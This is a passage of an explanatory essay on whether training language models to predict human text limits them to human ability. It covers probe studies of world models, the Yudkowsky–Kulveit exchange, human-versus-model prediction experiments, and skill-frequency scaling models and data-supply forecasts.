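The team then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The team trained the network a little further to predict forces, giving it the true force at only 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. A network that already tracked masses and distances should need very few examples, but this network's predictions were poor.

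In a larger version of the test with thousands of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor with access to the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

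A planet's path hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing the force at two points on each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had often recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict those moves. This seems at odds with the accurate probes of Li and colleagues, but a probe measures what a researcher can extract from the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network handles a new task after a few examples. Pre-training on games still helped considerably with some new tasks. A pre-trained transformer correctly identified whether black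 or white had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the earlier team had prepared its data. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. The network only partly learned this, and without accurate distances it could not have found a law that depends on distance.

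Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

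The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because every simulated planet orbited the same fixed mass, and predicting the next position from only two earlier ones nearly requires the acceleration, which gives the force. The result still shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force when the task requires it. But the networks that saw more positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's model therefore gave a lower prediction error than Newton's. Ellipses are a real feature of orbits, so whether the network "found the process" depends on which level of the process is meant.

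A model of the underlying process can make longer forecasts more accurate. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that learned to predict a swinging pendulum one step ahead from images. Over 400 steps, the ordinary network's typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians, compared with 0.22 when learned equations of motion generated the forecast. The equations had to generate the forecast, and a more accurate internal estimate of a physical quantity did not automatically improve long forecasts.

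### From small networks to large ones

Probes of small networks in the Othello experiments show that learning to predict tokens can lead a network to encode the process behind them. They don't establish how often this happens in a frontier model, because such a model learns from many processes at once and they compete for its capacity. Shai and colleagues note that for natural language a full set of beliefs would not fit in the network's internal space, so a large model must compress them somehow.

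A successful probe can also mislead, because it may find information that the network never uses. Experiments that alter the activations are stronger evidence for this reason. A failed probe may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong thing, as with the black and white discs. Because researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, probes are poorly suited to finding processes that people don't yet understand. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) therefore combines probes with a test of whether the model gives valid actions a higher probability than invalid ones.

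Two studies from 2026 examine cases between toy networks and real language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden setting subtly influenced its wording. The setting had eight possible values arranged in a ring and occasionally moved to a neighbouring value. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model only on this text. A probe of the new model's activations identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the set-up.

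Most of that success did not depend on learning how the setting moved. A second model, trained on text in which the setting jumped randomly among the same eight values, reached 52% on the same documents. The first model's advantage was real but small. Its internal arrangement of the eight values did contain the ring, with the values in the correct order out of 2,520 possible orders.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models, of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. Thirty of the processes were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training text. Without further training, the models learned to predict the letters as they read. Linear probes recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model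 and process. Swapping in an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models were using what the probes found.

The models did not use all the information in their activations to make predictions. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well. The result shows that ordinary language models can work out and track a simple unfamiliar process, but it does not show how they handle one as complicated as a writer's reasoning.

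Direct tests on leading commercial models are rarer. Vafa and colleagues ran a small one on three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though models of this kind can recite Newton's law. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they first had to guess what they were predicting. The poor results therefore may not show that the models have the concept but fail to apply it.

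Results also vary a lot by subject. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that even small language models can track people and things in a story better than human readers do. The paper contrasts the success in Othello with networks that gave nearly perfect directions through a city although their internal maps of it made no spatial sense.

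### Predicting a blunder

These mixed results raise the question of whether learning concepts and modelling processes differ in kind or only in degree. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that they differ in kind because next-token prediction models observations and not the hidden state behind them. This is correct about the training objective, since the loss depends only on tokens. But a network trained this way can still learn to represent hidden state, as the Othello network did when it encoded the board.

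A harder case is predicting a chess player's mistakes. Say a club player is about to leave her queen where a knight can take it. A model might predict this because the same move often follows similar moves in its training games. It might use a concept that chess teachers have put into words, such as beginners' tendency to overlook knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once). Or it might represent the position, the lines of play she is likely to consider and the point where she will stop looking.

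There is no sharp line between the second of these and the third. "Beginners overlook knight forks" can be refined to "players of about this rating overlook knight forks when they are attacking on the other side of the board and short of time". With enough such refinements, the list of rules becomes a rough model of her attention.

A more useful test is how well the predictions hold up when conditions change. If a player's time on the clock is halved, a process model should predict different blunders, while a list of her habits from slower games would predict the same ones. The Othello researchers ran this kind of test by using unreachable positions, and the orbit researchers did so by asking for forces. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so by this measure the difference between modelling a process and listing habits is one of degree.

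Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games between human experts, the closest these experiments come to predicting human choices. The moves predicted by the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made them legal, while those predicted by the expert-trained network also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. Its internal board was less accurate, with probes wrong on at least 9.4% of squares, and 5.2% of its top predictions were illegal. It had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether human choices made the board harder to learn.

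A model of what people think still differs in kind from a model of what they are thinking about. In the chess case, a model that copied only the player's own search would predict the blunder without representing the threat to her queen. Likewise, a more detailed model of seismologists' beliefs is still not a model of a fault, and the two differ exactly where the seismologists are wrong. The third premise counts both the writers' thinking and the events they describe as generating processes. A better model of the thinking gives a more faithful imitation, errors included, while a better model of the events could supply answers that the writers did not have.

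## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects a simple argument that language models can never exceed human ability. According to the argument, people wrote the training text, so a model that reproduced how people think would predict the text as well as anything could, and training would not push it further. Nardo illustrates the argument with two examples. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome is not in the training text, and a model can predict that text without knowing it. The same applies to proofs of theorems that no mathematician can prove.

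The argument that predicting human text limits a model to human ability has two mistakes. Predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, and what people write has causes other than the people themselves. If the argument were right, a model trained only on human text could not have a pseudo-plateau, because its performance would level off and never rise again.

### Harder to predict than to write

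Yudkowsky (2023) makes the first point with several examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One involves hash functions, which turn any text into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to recover the original text (the plaintext) than repeated guessing.

Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext of eight random lowercase letters. Whoever made the page picked the letters first and then computed the hashes with a program, but a model predicting the page sees each hash first and has to work out the letters. There are about 209 billion possibilities, so a model that can't reverse the hash has a loss of 37.6 bits on each plaintext. A model that could reverse it would have a loss of zero, even though no person can do this.

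Another example is text that lists the product of two primes before the primes themselves, such as "2,021, 43, 47". The writer can start with the primes and multiply them, which is easy even when each has hundreds of digits. A model predicting the text must find the primes from their product, which is extremely hard at that size. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than whatever produced the text. He did not expect a GPT model to succeed with large primes.

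Ordinary writing contains milder cases. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. If people could do that reliably, they wouldn't need the experiment. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

Predicting an error can also take more knowledge than making it. A student needs no special ability to write that 7 × 8 is 54, but someone who predicts that the student will write 54, rather than 56 or 63, has to know something about the student's mistakes that the student doesn't. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who guesses which errors her character will make and reproduces them on stage. She isn't necessarily as error-prone as the character.

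A model also has much less time than a writer. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse or several months on a paper, and the discarded drafts rarely appear in the finished text. The model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. Yudkowsky estimated that this pass takes perhaps 200 steps for GPT-4.

His last example is a person who makes up words on request and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Anyone can make up words, but a mind that heard the first three, read the speaker's entire social media history and then gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would be far more capable than the speaker.

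### Text with causes other than people

The second mistake in the ceiling argument is to assume that the text people post online can only reflect human ability. For example, the internet contains games that the chess engine Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, played against itself. Nardo argues that to predict those moves really well, a model would have to learn chess at Stockfish's level.

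Nardo gives two senses in which a model might have learned to play strong chess. Its parameters might contain something that works as a chess engine. Or someone might be able to build a strong engine with little extra work by showing the model the start of a game labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish, playing the move it predicts, and repeating this until the game ends. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out either one, not that a real model could manage them, since its architecture may be unsuited to chess. Nardo prefers to think of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with people as the part of it that touches the keyboard.

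The order of a text can also make it harder to predict than to produce. Tom Shlomi, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that many texts give an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records in the training set name the winner first, someone could give a good enough predictor the heading "White wins" and get strong moves for White. If a text lists a logic circuit's output before its inputs, the predictor has to find inputs that would produce that output, which can be enormously hard, while the author only had to run the circuit forwards. Shlomi didn't expect any real model to solve such problems in general, but he blamed that on architecture and training methods, not on the loss.

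Another reader objected that a model trained only on human games would learn to predict how someone like Magnus Carlsen plays, and that Stockfish would still beat it easily. This seems right if the training set contains no engine games and no other evidence of how to play better.

Some people think a model could surpass the people it learns from even where everything that shaped their text is human. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the ceiling argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas that make people behave as they do. He said a model with that understanding could work out what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. He thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely. Dearnaley's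 thought experiment about a person with an IQ of 1,000 suggests otherwise, because training never tests a model's guess about such a person. Sutskever's answer therefore depends on how far a model can extrapolate from the people who wrote its training text.

### The limit of text prediction

Some writers go further and argue that a model that kept lowering its loss on human text would, in the limit, become far more generally intelligent than any person. Most tasks wouldn't lead to general intelligence in this way. A perfect Go player needs to know only Go, whereas text covers nearly everything that people do and observe. On this view, the limiting model would know at least everything people have recorded about the world, and it could also draw conclusions by combining records that nobody has put together.

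Several caveats apply. People know how to do many things that they have never written down. A given network may be unable to represent what the limit requires, however long it is trained. Gao's idea of resolution also implies that the text may not be enough to identify our world. If two universes differed only in the chemistry of a planet that no telescope has ever detected, people in both would write the same text.

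*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) illustrates the distance between text and the world with Plato's cave, where people know reality only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a model trained on text is in a second cave, further from the world, and learns by listening to the people in the first cave talk.

The limiting model's output could also differ greatly from the best answer it could compute. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that generating a document one token at a time is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document at once. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce people's mistakes, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. If the prompt looked like a blogger's speculation about an experiment that nobody has run, the model would produce a blogger's guess, even if it could compute the true result.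 To get the true result, a user would need a prompt whose most likely continuation was that result.

### Kulveit on limited learners

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky the day after the post appeared. He agreed that predicting internet text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, and that in the limit the task's difficulty is unbounded. But he objected to Yudkowsky's further argument that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, which Yudkowsky called a "naked mathematical truth", and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

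Kulveit's counterexample was the human brain, which, among other things, predicts its own sensory input. That task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. To anticipate what the data would look like, the friend needed a mental model of huge numbers of particle collisions and of the detectors and computers that processed them. Doing the task without limits would require understanding everything that anyone could understand about the observable universe. People face this task from birth and still have only human abilities, so the difficulty of a task is little evidence of the ability of whoever is working on it.

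Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison. It draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting the next piece of sensory data and adjusting its connections to predict better. Knowing that tigers pounce, for example, helps a person predict what they are about to see and feel. The resulting brain can also do arithmetic, and a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about predicting sensations.

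For Kulveit, the important fact about people and GPTs is that both have limited resources. A limited learner does best to use them where they most reduce its prediction error, and he thought this changed what we should conclude from Yudkowsky's examples. In his view, a mind that could give "mongo" a 20% chance would be so far beyond superintelligence that we can learn nothing about GPT from it. A more realistic model would devote very little capacity to strings of made-up words.

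He divided errors into systematic and random ones. If a student always forgets to carry the one, the simplest way to predict the answers is often to run the same faulty procedure, which is imitation. Random slips are more like lottery numbers, which are impossible to predict, and trying to predict them doesn't make people any cleverer. In a later comment, he offered a reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made the reader smarter.

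Yudkowsky answered that he had been responding to a particular argument, that AIs trained to imitate human text shouldn't learn abilities people lack because imitation doesn't require them. He agreed that GPT's task is not harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to solve, if the comparison ignores how well people actually do them, but his point was that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task.

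Kulveit accepted that the original argument was wrong but still doubted that the two tasks could be ranked by difficulty, because the ranking depends on how good the performance must be. Predicting the signals from one's retina well enough to live as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but this compares a modest standard with an extreme one. If the standard for text is what GPT-4 achieved, there is no clear order, because people and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but this is very little evidence of which is more intelligent. Kulveit was also unsure what counted as a task that people evolved to solve, and asked whether the Moon landings did.

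The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point with a variant of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without breaking the encryption, since random play does equally well.

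Another reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that training modifies a GPT after a bad prediction, whereas nobody performs brain surgery on a person who predicts badly. Kulveit replied that a brain also changes slightly whenever it predicts wrongly. The difference that worried him was that human brains, unlike GPTs, don't multiply in size every few months. A limit set by the learner's resources can rise as developers build bigger models, even if the task stays the same.

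The dispute came up again when readers reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One complained that Yudkowsky had reached a correct conclusion by an invalid argument. A defender read the post as claiming that training still pushes a model with roughly human abilities toward greater ability, because some of the changes that would lower its loss require better inference than people are capable of. Yudkowsky endorsed a similar reading, that training a system on something people do imperfectly does not guarantee that it will end up only as competent as they are. On that reading, the argument is valid and compatible with nearly everything in Kulveit's reply.

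### A long road without a ceiling

Predicting human text therefore doesn't in itself limit a model to human ability. A model could still be limited to that level for another reason, such as the network being unable to represent the answer or the text not containing enough information to determine it. The argument also doesn't establish how long a pseudo-plateau at human level would last. A model at that level can lower its loss through better inference, but it can also do so by memorising more names or matching more authors' habits. If those are easier to learn, training may mostly improve them for a long time.

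In the hash example, there are 37.6 bits to gain on every line, but a model could train on such lines indefinitely without gaining any of them. A nearly correct method for reversing a good hash predicts no better than guessing, so small changes to the parameters don't gradually improve the predictions. Results sections are easier to learn to predict, because a slightly better grasp of chemistry gives slightly better predictions about chemical experiments. How long a model takes to make these gains will therefore depend on the subject.

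Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. He suggested asking a model to predict how a news story turns out, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. In 2023 he thought each method worked better in some ways. Near the limit, copying the steps would add almost nothing, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then. The more a model depends on copied steps, the more reason there is to expect slower progress once it has learned the best steps people have written down.

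One of the later reviewers thought the question had no practical importance by 2024, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that the pre-training objective doesn't determine what the finished system can do, since a predictor connected to tools can choose actions and use the results in its next predictions. The forecast already assumes that other methods take over from pre-training, so neither point settles it.

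### People against language models in 2022

Models passed human level at prediction itself long ago. In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 guessed the next token correctly almost twice as often as people did. The original write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, put GPT-3's accuracy at 49%, and the later paper revised it to 56%. Before the experiment, a commonly cited comparison had people ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure was estimated by asking people to rate how human various sentences seemed, fitting a curve to the ratings for weak models, and extending the curve far beyond the data.

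The researchers' second game estimated people's loss, the measure that models are trained to minimize. Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 possible next tokens, so each round showed a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next one. One was the real token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. Fifty-four people took part and were paid $15 per half-hour set, and the estimate used 1,640 comparisons.

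Comparisons like these can determine a probability. Suppose the real token is "horse", and a player thinks it is twice as likely as "cow" and twice as likely as "farm", with no other token possible. Relative to "horse", the three likelihoods are 1, ½ and ½, which add up to 2, so the player's probability for "horse" is ½ and the loss is 1 bit. The researchers compared the real token with only a sample of alternatives and estimated the full sum from those.

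By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small and even a toy model with two layers and 14 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first because the calculation assumes that all players would give the same probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues thought people scored poorly partly because they struggled to put accurate numbers on their expectations, and not only because they lacked skill with language.

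Readers objected more broadly that nobody has spent years practicing guessing tokens the way the Go champions whom DeepMind's AlphaGo beat had practiced Go. One reader argued that the brain may predict language very well internally without those predictions affecting the choices a person makes in an unfamiliar game.

People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times give some evidence of how well they predict text without asking them to guess. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that, at first, better language models gave probabilities that matched people's reading times more closely. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed. Newer models assigned words higher probabilities than readers seemed to, and the gap grew as the models improved. Reading times don't measure the brain's predictions directly,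 but they suggest that the models' lead wasn't just a product of the guessing games.

### Better prediction without better writing

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but much worse at writing it. Part of the explanation is memory. Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence naming the city where Elvis Presley was born. A reader who has forgotten the fact can't predict "Tupelo", but the fact probably appeared many times in a model's training data. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also keep an exact record of the passage they are processing. When a text repeats an earlier section, they can give the repeated words a probability close to 1, which people can't do. Both kinds of memory lower the loss without any improvement in reasoning.

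The loss also counts every token equally, including many that nobody cares about. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing a model would check whether it continues with "Kenya". Training gives as much weight to predicting "rainy" after "It was a" and "capital" after "the" as it does to predicting "Kenya", although those two words depend mostly on the author's choice of words.

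Writing is also less demanding than prediction in that a writer needs only one good continuation. Someone who has written "The farmer sold the" can continue with "tractor". A predictor has to estimate how often authors would write "tractor", "horse", "land" or any other word, and the capacity it uses for this does little to improve the stories it writes. The original write-up suggests that a model trained only to write coherently would write better than a predictor of the same size but predict worse. One commenter compared this to a robot that learns tennis by imitating experts. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it played as well as a person, rather than when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement better than a person could.

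Coherence over a long text eventually affects a model's next-token loss. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* shows that if some test of limited complexity can distinguish a model's generated passages from real ones, the model's loss can be reduced. A story fails such a test if a dead character later reappears alive, so a better predictor would make that mistake less often. But a contradiction like this may involve only a few words among thousands, so a model can have a much lower average loss than people and still have to learn most of what makes a story coherent.

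## Why progress beyond human concepts could be slow

The fourth premise of the plateau argument is that modelling the processes behind human text is much harder than learning the concepts in it. Several reasons for this are plausible, but most face the objection that they don't explain why progress would slow near human level in particular. If each gain is harder than the last at every level of capability, models improve more and more slowly but pass human level without a plateau there.

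### Rare skills barely lower the loss

Pre-training lowers a model's average loss over all tokens, so the value of learning a pattern depends on both how often it comes up and how much it helps each time. If a spelling regularity saves 0.1 bits on one token in 100, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits. A reasoning skill might save 2 bits but apply to only one token in a million, so learning it would lower the average loss by 0.000002 bits, which is 500 times less.

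In 2021, Gao used this imbalance to explain why GPT-3 had impeccable grammar but tended to lose coherence over longer passages. A model gets a much lower loss by learning to write grammatical paragraphs full of false statements than by learning to write true statements with bad grammar. Gao therefore expected models to learn simple patterns first, such as which words go together, and logical reasoning much later. In an extreme case, a model might memorise the name of every town on Earth and learn to make typing errors exactly as people do before its reasoning improved at all.

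He described two ways the scaling laws could stop holding. In the weak scenario, the loss gradually rises above the predicted curve. It might level off above the irreducible loss, or approach it so slowly that nobody can afford to get close. These two cases would be hard to tell apart, since nobody knows exactly what the irreducible loss is. Models would keep improving but never model the world well enough to be very useful, and developers would eventually try something else. This could happen because there are too many simple patterns for any affordable model to learn, or because people and the world are too hard to model even after a model has learned those patterns.

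In the strong scenario, the loss follows the curve to the irreducible loss, because a large enough model learns the process that generates the text in as much detail as the text allows. Reasoning would improve slowly and then suddenly, and Gao warned that people would get very little notice. During the jump, scores on reasoning tests would change enormously while the loss kept falling smoothly.

Neither scenario puts the slow progress at human level. When Gao wrote, people were comparing GPT-3's logical reasoning with a three-year-old's, so he was describing slow progress from a level far below any adult's.

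The imbalance also depends on the loss function, and Gao thought a different one might remove it. Even light selection, such as picking the best of eight samples (about three bits), made GPT-3's writing much more coherent. A model could improve its predictions by the same three bits by memorising trivia, without writing any better.

### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same imbalance. The essay follows a model through training, with the loss measured in bits per character. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers the loss to about 5, vocabulary and punctuation lower it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to a little below 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and each further reduction of 0.1 bit is harder to gain than the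 one before.

By then, serious mistakes have very little effect on the loss. One of Branwen's examples is a 73-character sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has a loss one bit higher there than a model that predicts "she" with certainty, or about 0.014 bits per character. Failing to account for a character's death ten sentences earlier adds less than 0.0001 bits per character.

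Branwen concluded that once a model has learned the easy patterns, the loss it can still remove comes from failures of reasoning and common sense, so a small further reduction could bring a large gain in intelligence. Branwen compared this to people's decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs, and people differ mostly in rare choices, but a single such choice can put someone in prison.

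Later evidence weakens one part of the argument. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and suggested that a model that reached this level would understand everything that people do. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, had a loss of 1.97 nats per token, or about 2.8 bits. At roughly four characters per token, the figure Villalobos and colleagues use, that is also about 0.7 bits per character. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but Chinchilla roughly matched the human figure without understanding everything that people do.

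The claim about the last bits doesn't depend on a human benchmark, though, and Gao would agree with most of it. Both writers thought reasoning accounts for a tiny share of the loss, but they differed in how confident they were that an affordable model would learn to reason. Branwen raised the same doubts as Gao, including that a model might use all its training to learn surface patterns, but took GPT-3's success as evidence that this wasn't happening.

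The pseudonymous blogger nost thought GPT-3 was weaker evidence than that in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. nost accepted that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but asked how much computation it would take to get noticeably closer to one. If the important abilities appear only with the last small reductions in loss, it could take a hundred more tenfold increases in computation. nost expected larger models mainly to make GPT-3's existing strengths more reliable. GPT-4's exam results two years later are evidence against this.

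### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a mathematical model of the idea that networks learn frequent patterns first. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. The network learns them in order of how often they are useful, and the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After the network has learned n skills, the remaining removable loss is proportional to 1/n^α.

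This is the same kind of curve as the scaling law. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, α is also the exponent for model size, which is about 0.35 in the refitted law. The tenth skill then comes up about 1/22 as often as the first, and the thousandth about 1/11,000 as often. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, learning ten times as many skills takes 22 times as much text and removes a little over half of the remaining loss.

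Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed such a law. Each puzzle was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Networks typically went from failing a puzzle to solving it at a particular scale, and they solved the common puzzles first, but their average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, perhaps because several skills contribute to each prediction.

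Later work gives stronger evidence that the smooth loss curve is made up of steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token typically stayed level, fell over a short interval and levelled off again. For many tokens the fall came early in training, and for progressively fewer it came later. The distribution of these times was enough to reproduce the shape of the overall curve.

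Frequency only partly explains the order in which models learn skills. The skills model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), or about 0.26, but the refitted scaling law has 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training steps and finds that a rival "Domino" model fits published results better. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that different models acquire skills in a consistent order, with combined skills coming after their parts. A model may therefore learn a rare skill sooner than its frequency suggests if it already has the parts. This weakens the arithmetic at the start of this section, which assumes a model must learn the reasoning skill from scratch.

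### How much notice a late jump would give

The skills model also helps us judge Gao's warning. Single abilities do sometimes appear with little notice. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times and changing only the random starting point. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, although language models improve smoothly overall during training.

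Reasoning as a whole would improve suddenly only if a model learned many skills at about the same time. If reasoning consists of thousands of skills that occur with different frequencies, a model would learn them one by one, and people would see its scores rise gradually. A sudden general improvement is more likely if many of those skills depend on the same missing component.

Long tasks could also cause surprises, for the same reason as the ten-digit answers that earn credit only if every digit is right. In a reply to nost, a reader named janus calculated that a model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time almost never finishes, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of the time.

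More careful measurement can give some advance notice of new abilities. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" whichever president the question asks for, and that only models with about 3 billion put the presidents in order. nost gave small models a list of presidents with dates in office and looked at the models' guesses for each next name. The right name was often among the top ten guesses even when it wasn't first.

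### Why frequency alone doesn't single out human level

The skills model includes nothing about people. It predicts diminishing returns at every stage, because learning ten times as many skills always requires the same multiple of text. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a similar power law in how often positions occur in Connect Four and Pentago games played by AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, without human games.

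A flat stretch would need a gap in the skill frequencies, with few skills to learn at some point and many much rarer ones beyond it. nost mentions a related idea from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in which the data are shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and thin in others. A model learns the broad directions first, and only a very large model can learn the structure in the thin ones. Improvement from scaling would slow down between the two, but we can't tell from this idea at what level of ability that would happen.

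One reason to expect a gap near the limit of human knowledge is that people repeat one another. An idea that one person puts into words can end up in thousands of texts, but a model could only use scattered evidence to infer an idea that nobody has had. However, ideas become rarer in text well before that limit. A textbook idea might be in a million documents and a specialist's idea in a dozen. If so, progress would slow gradually, starting somewhere between the level of a well-educated adult and that of the best specialists. Wang and colleagues found that learning times roughly followed a power law, without a large gap, but their models were too small to settle what happens near the level of the best specialists.

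Developers can also change how often each skill appears in the training data. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens a model was about to learn, its loss on new text fell 11% faster. In the opening example, the reasoning skill would be worth as much as the spelling rule if the training set used it 500 times as often. But developers need enough text that uses the skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that, in the skills model, repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills.

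### Running out of text

Forecasts of when developers will run out of text have changed. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continued, the largest training sets would match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They would reach it a year or two earlier if developers kept training models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

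The 2024 estimate starts from the web pages that Google indexes, which contain roughly 510 trillion tokens. Only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, but training on the same text repeatedly can be worth up to about five times as much as training on it once. Training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate the 10-trillion-token sets of 2024 would grow thirtyfold in just under four years.

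Villalobos and colleagues also considered ways to get more text. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold a great deal of text, but using all of it would breach people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Better training methods help more. They had been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly by using data more efficiently.

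The refitted scaling law can be used to estimate roughly how much the remaining text would reduce loss. Going from 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, to 300 trillion would reduce the data term from about 0.031 nats to 0.010, though the formula is unreliable this far beyond the runs it was fitted to. That reduction is tiny compared with the irreducible loss of 1.82 nats, but the 0.010 nats left over is enough to cover the loss from more than 7,000 skills as rare as the reasoning skill in the opening example. If Branwen is right about the last bits, running out of text at that point could matter a lot.

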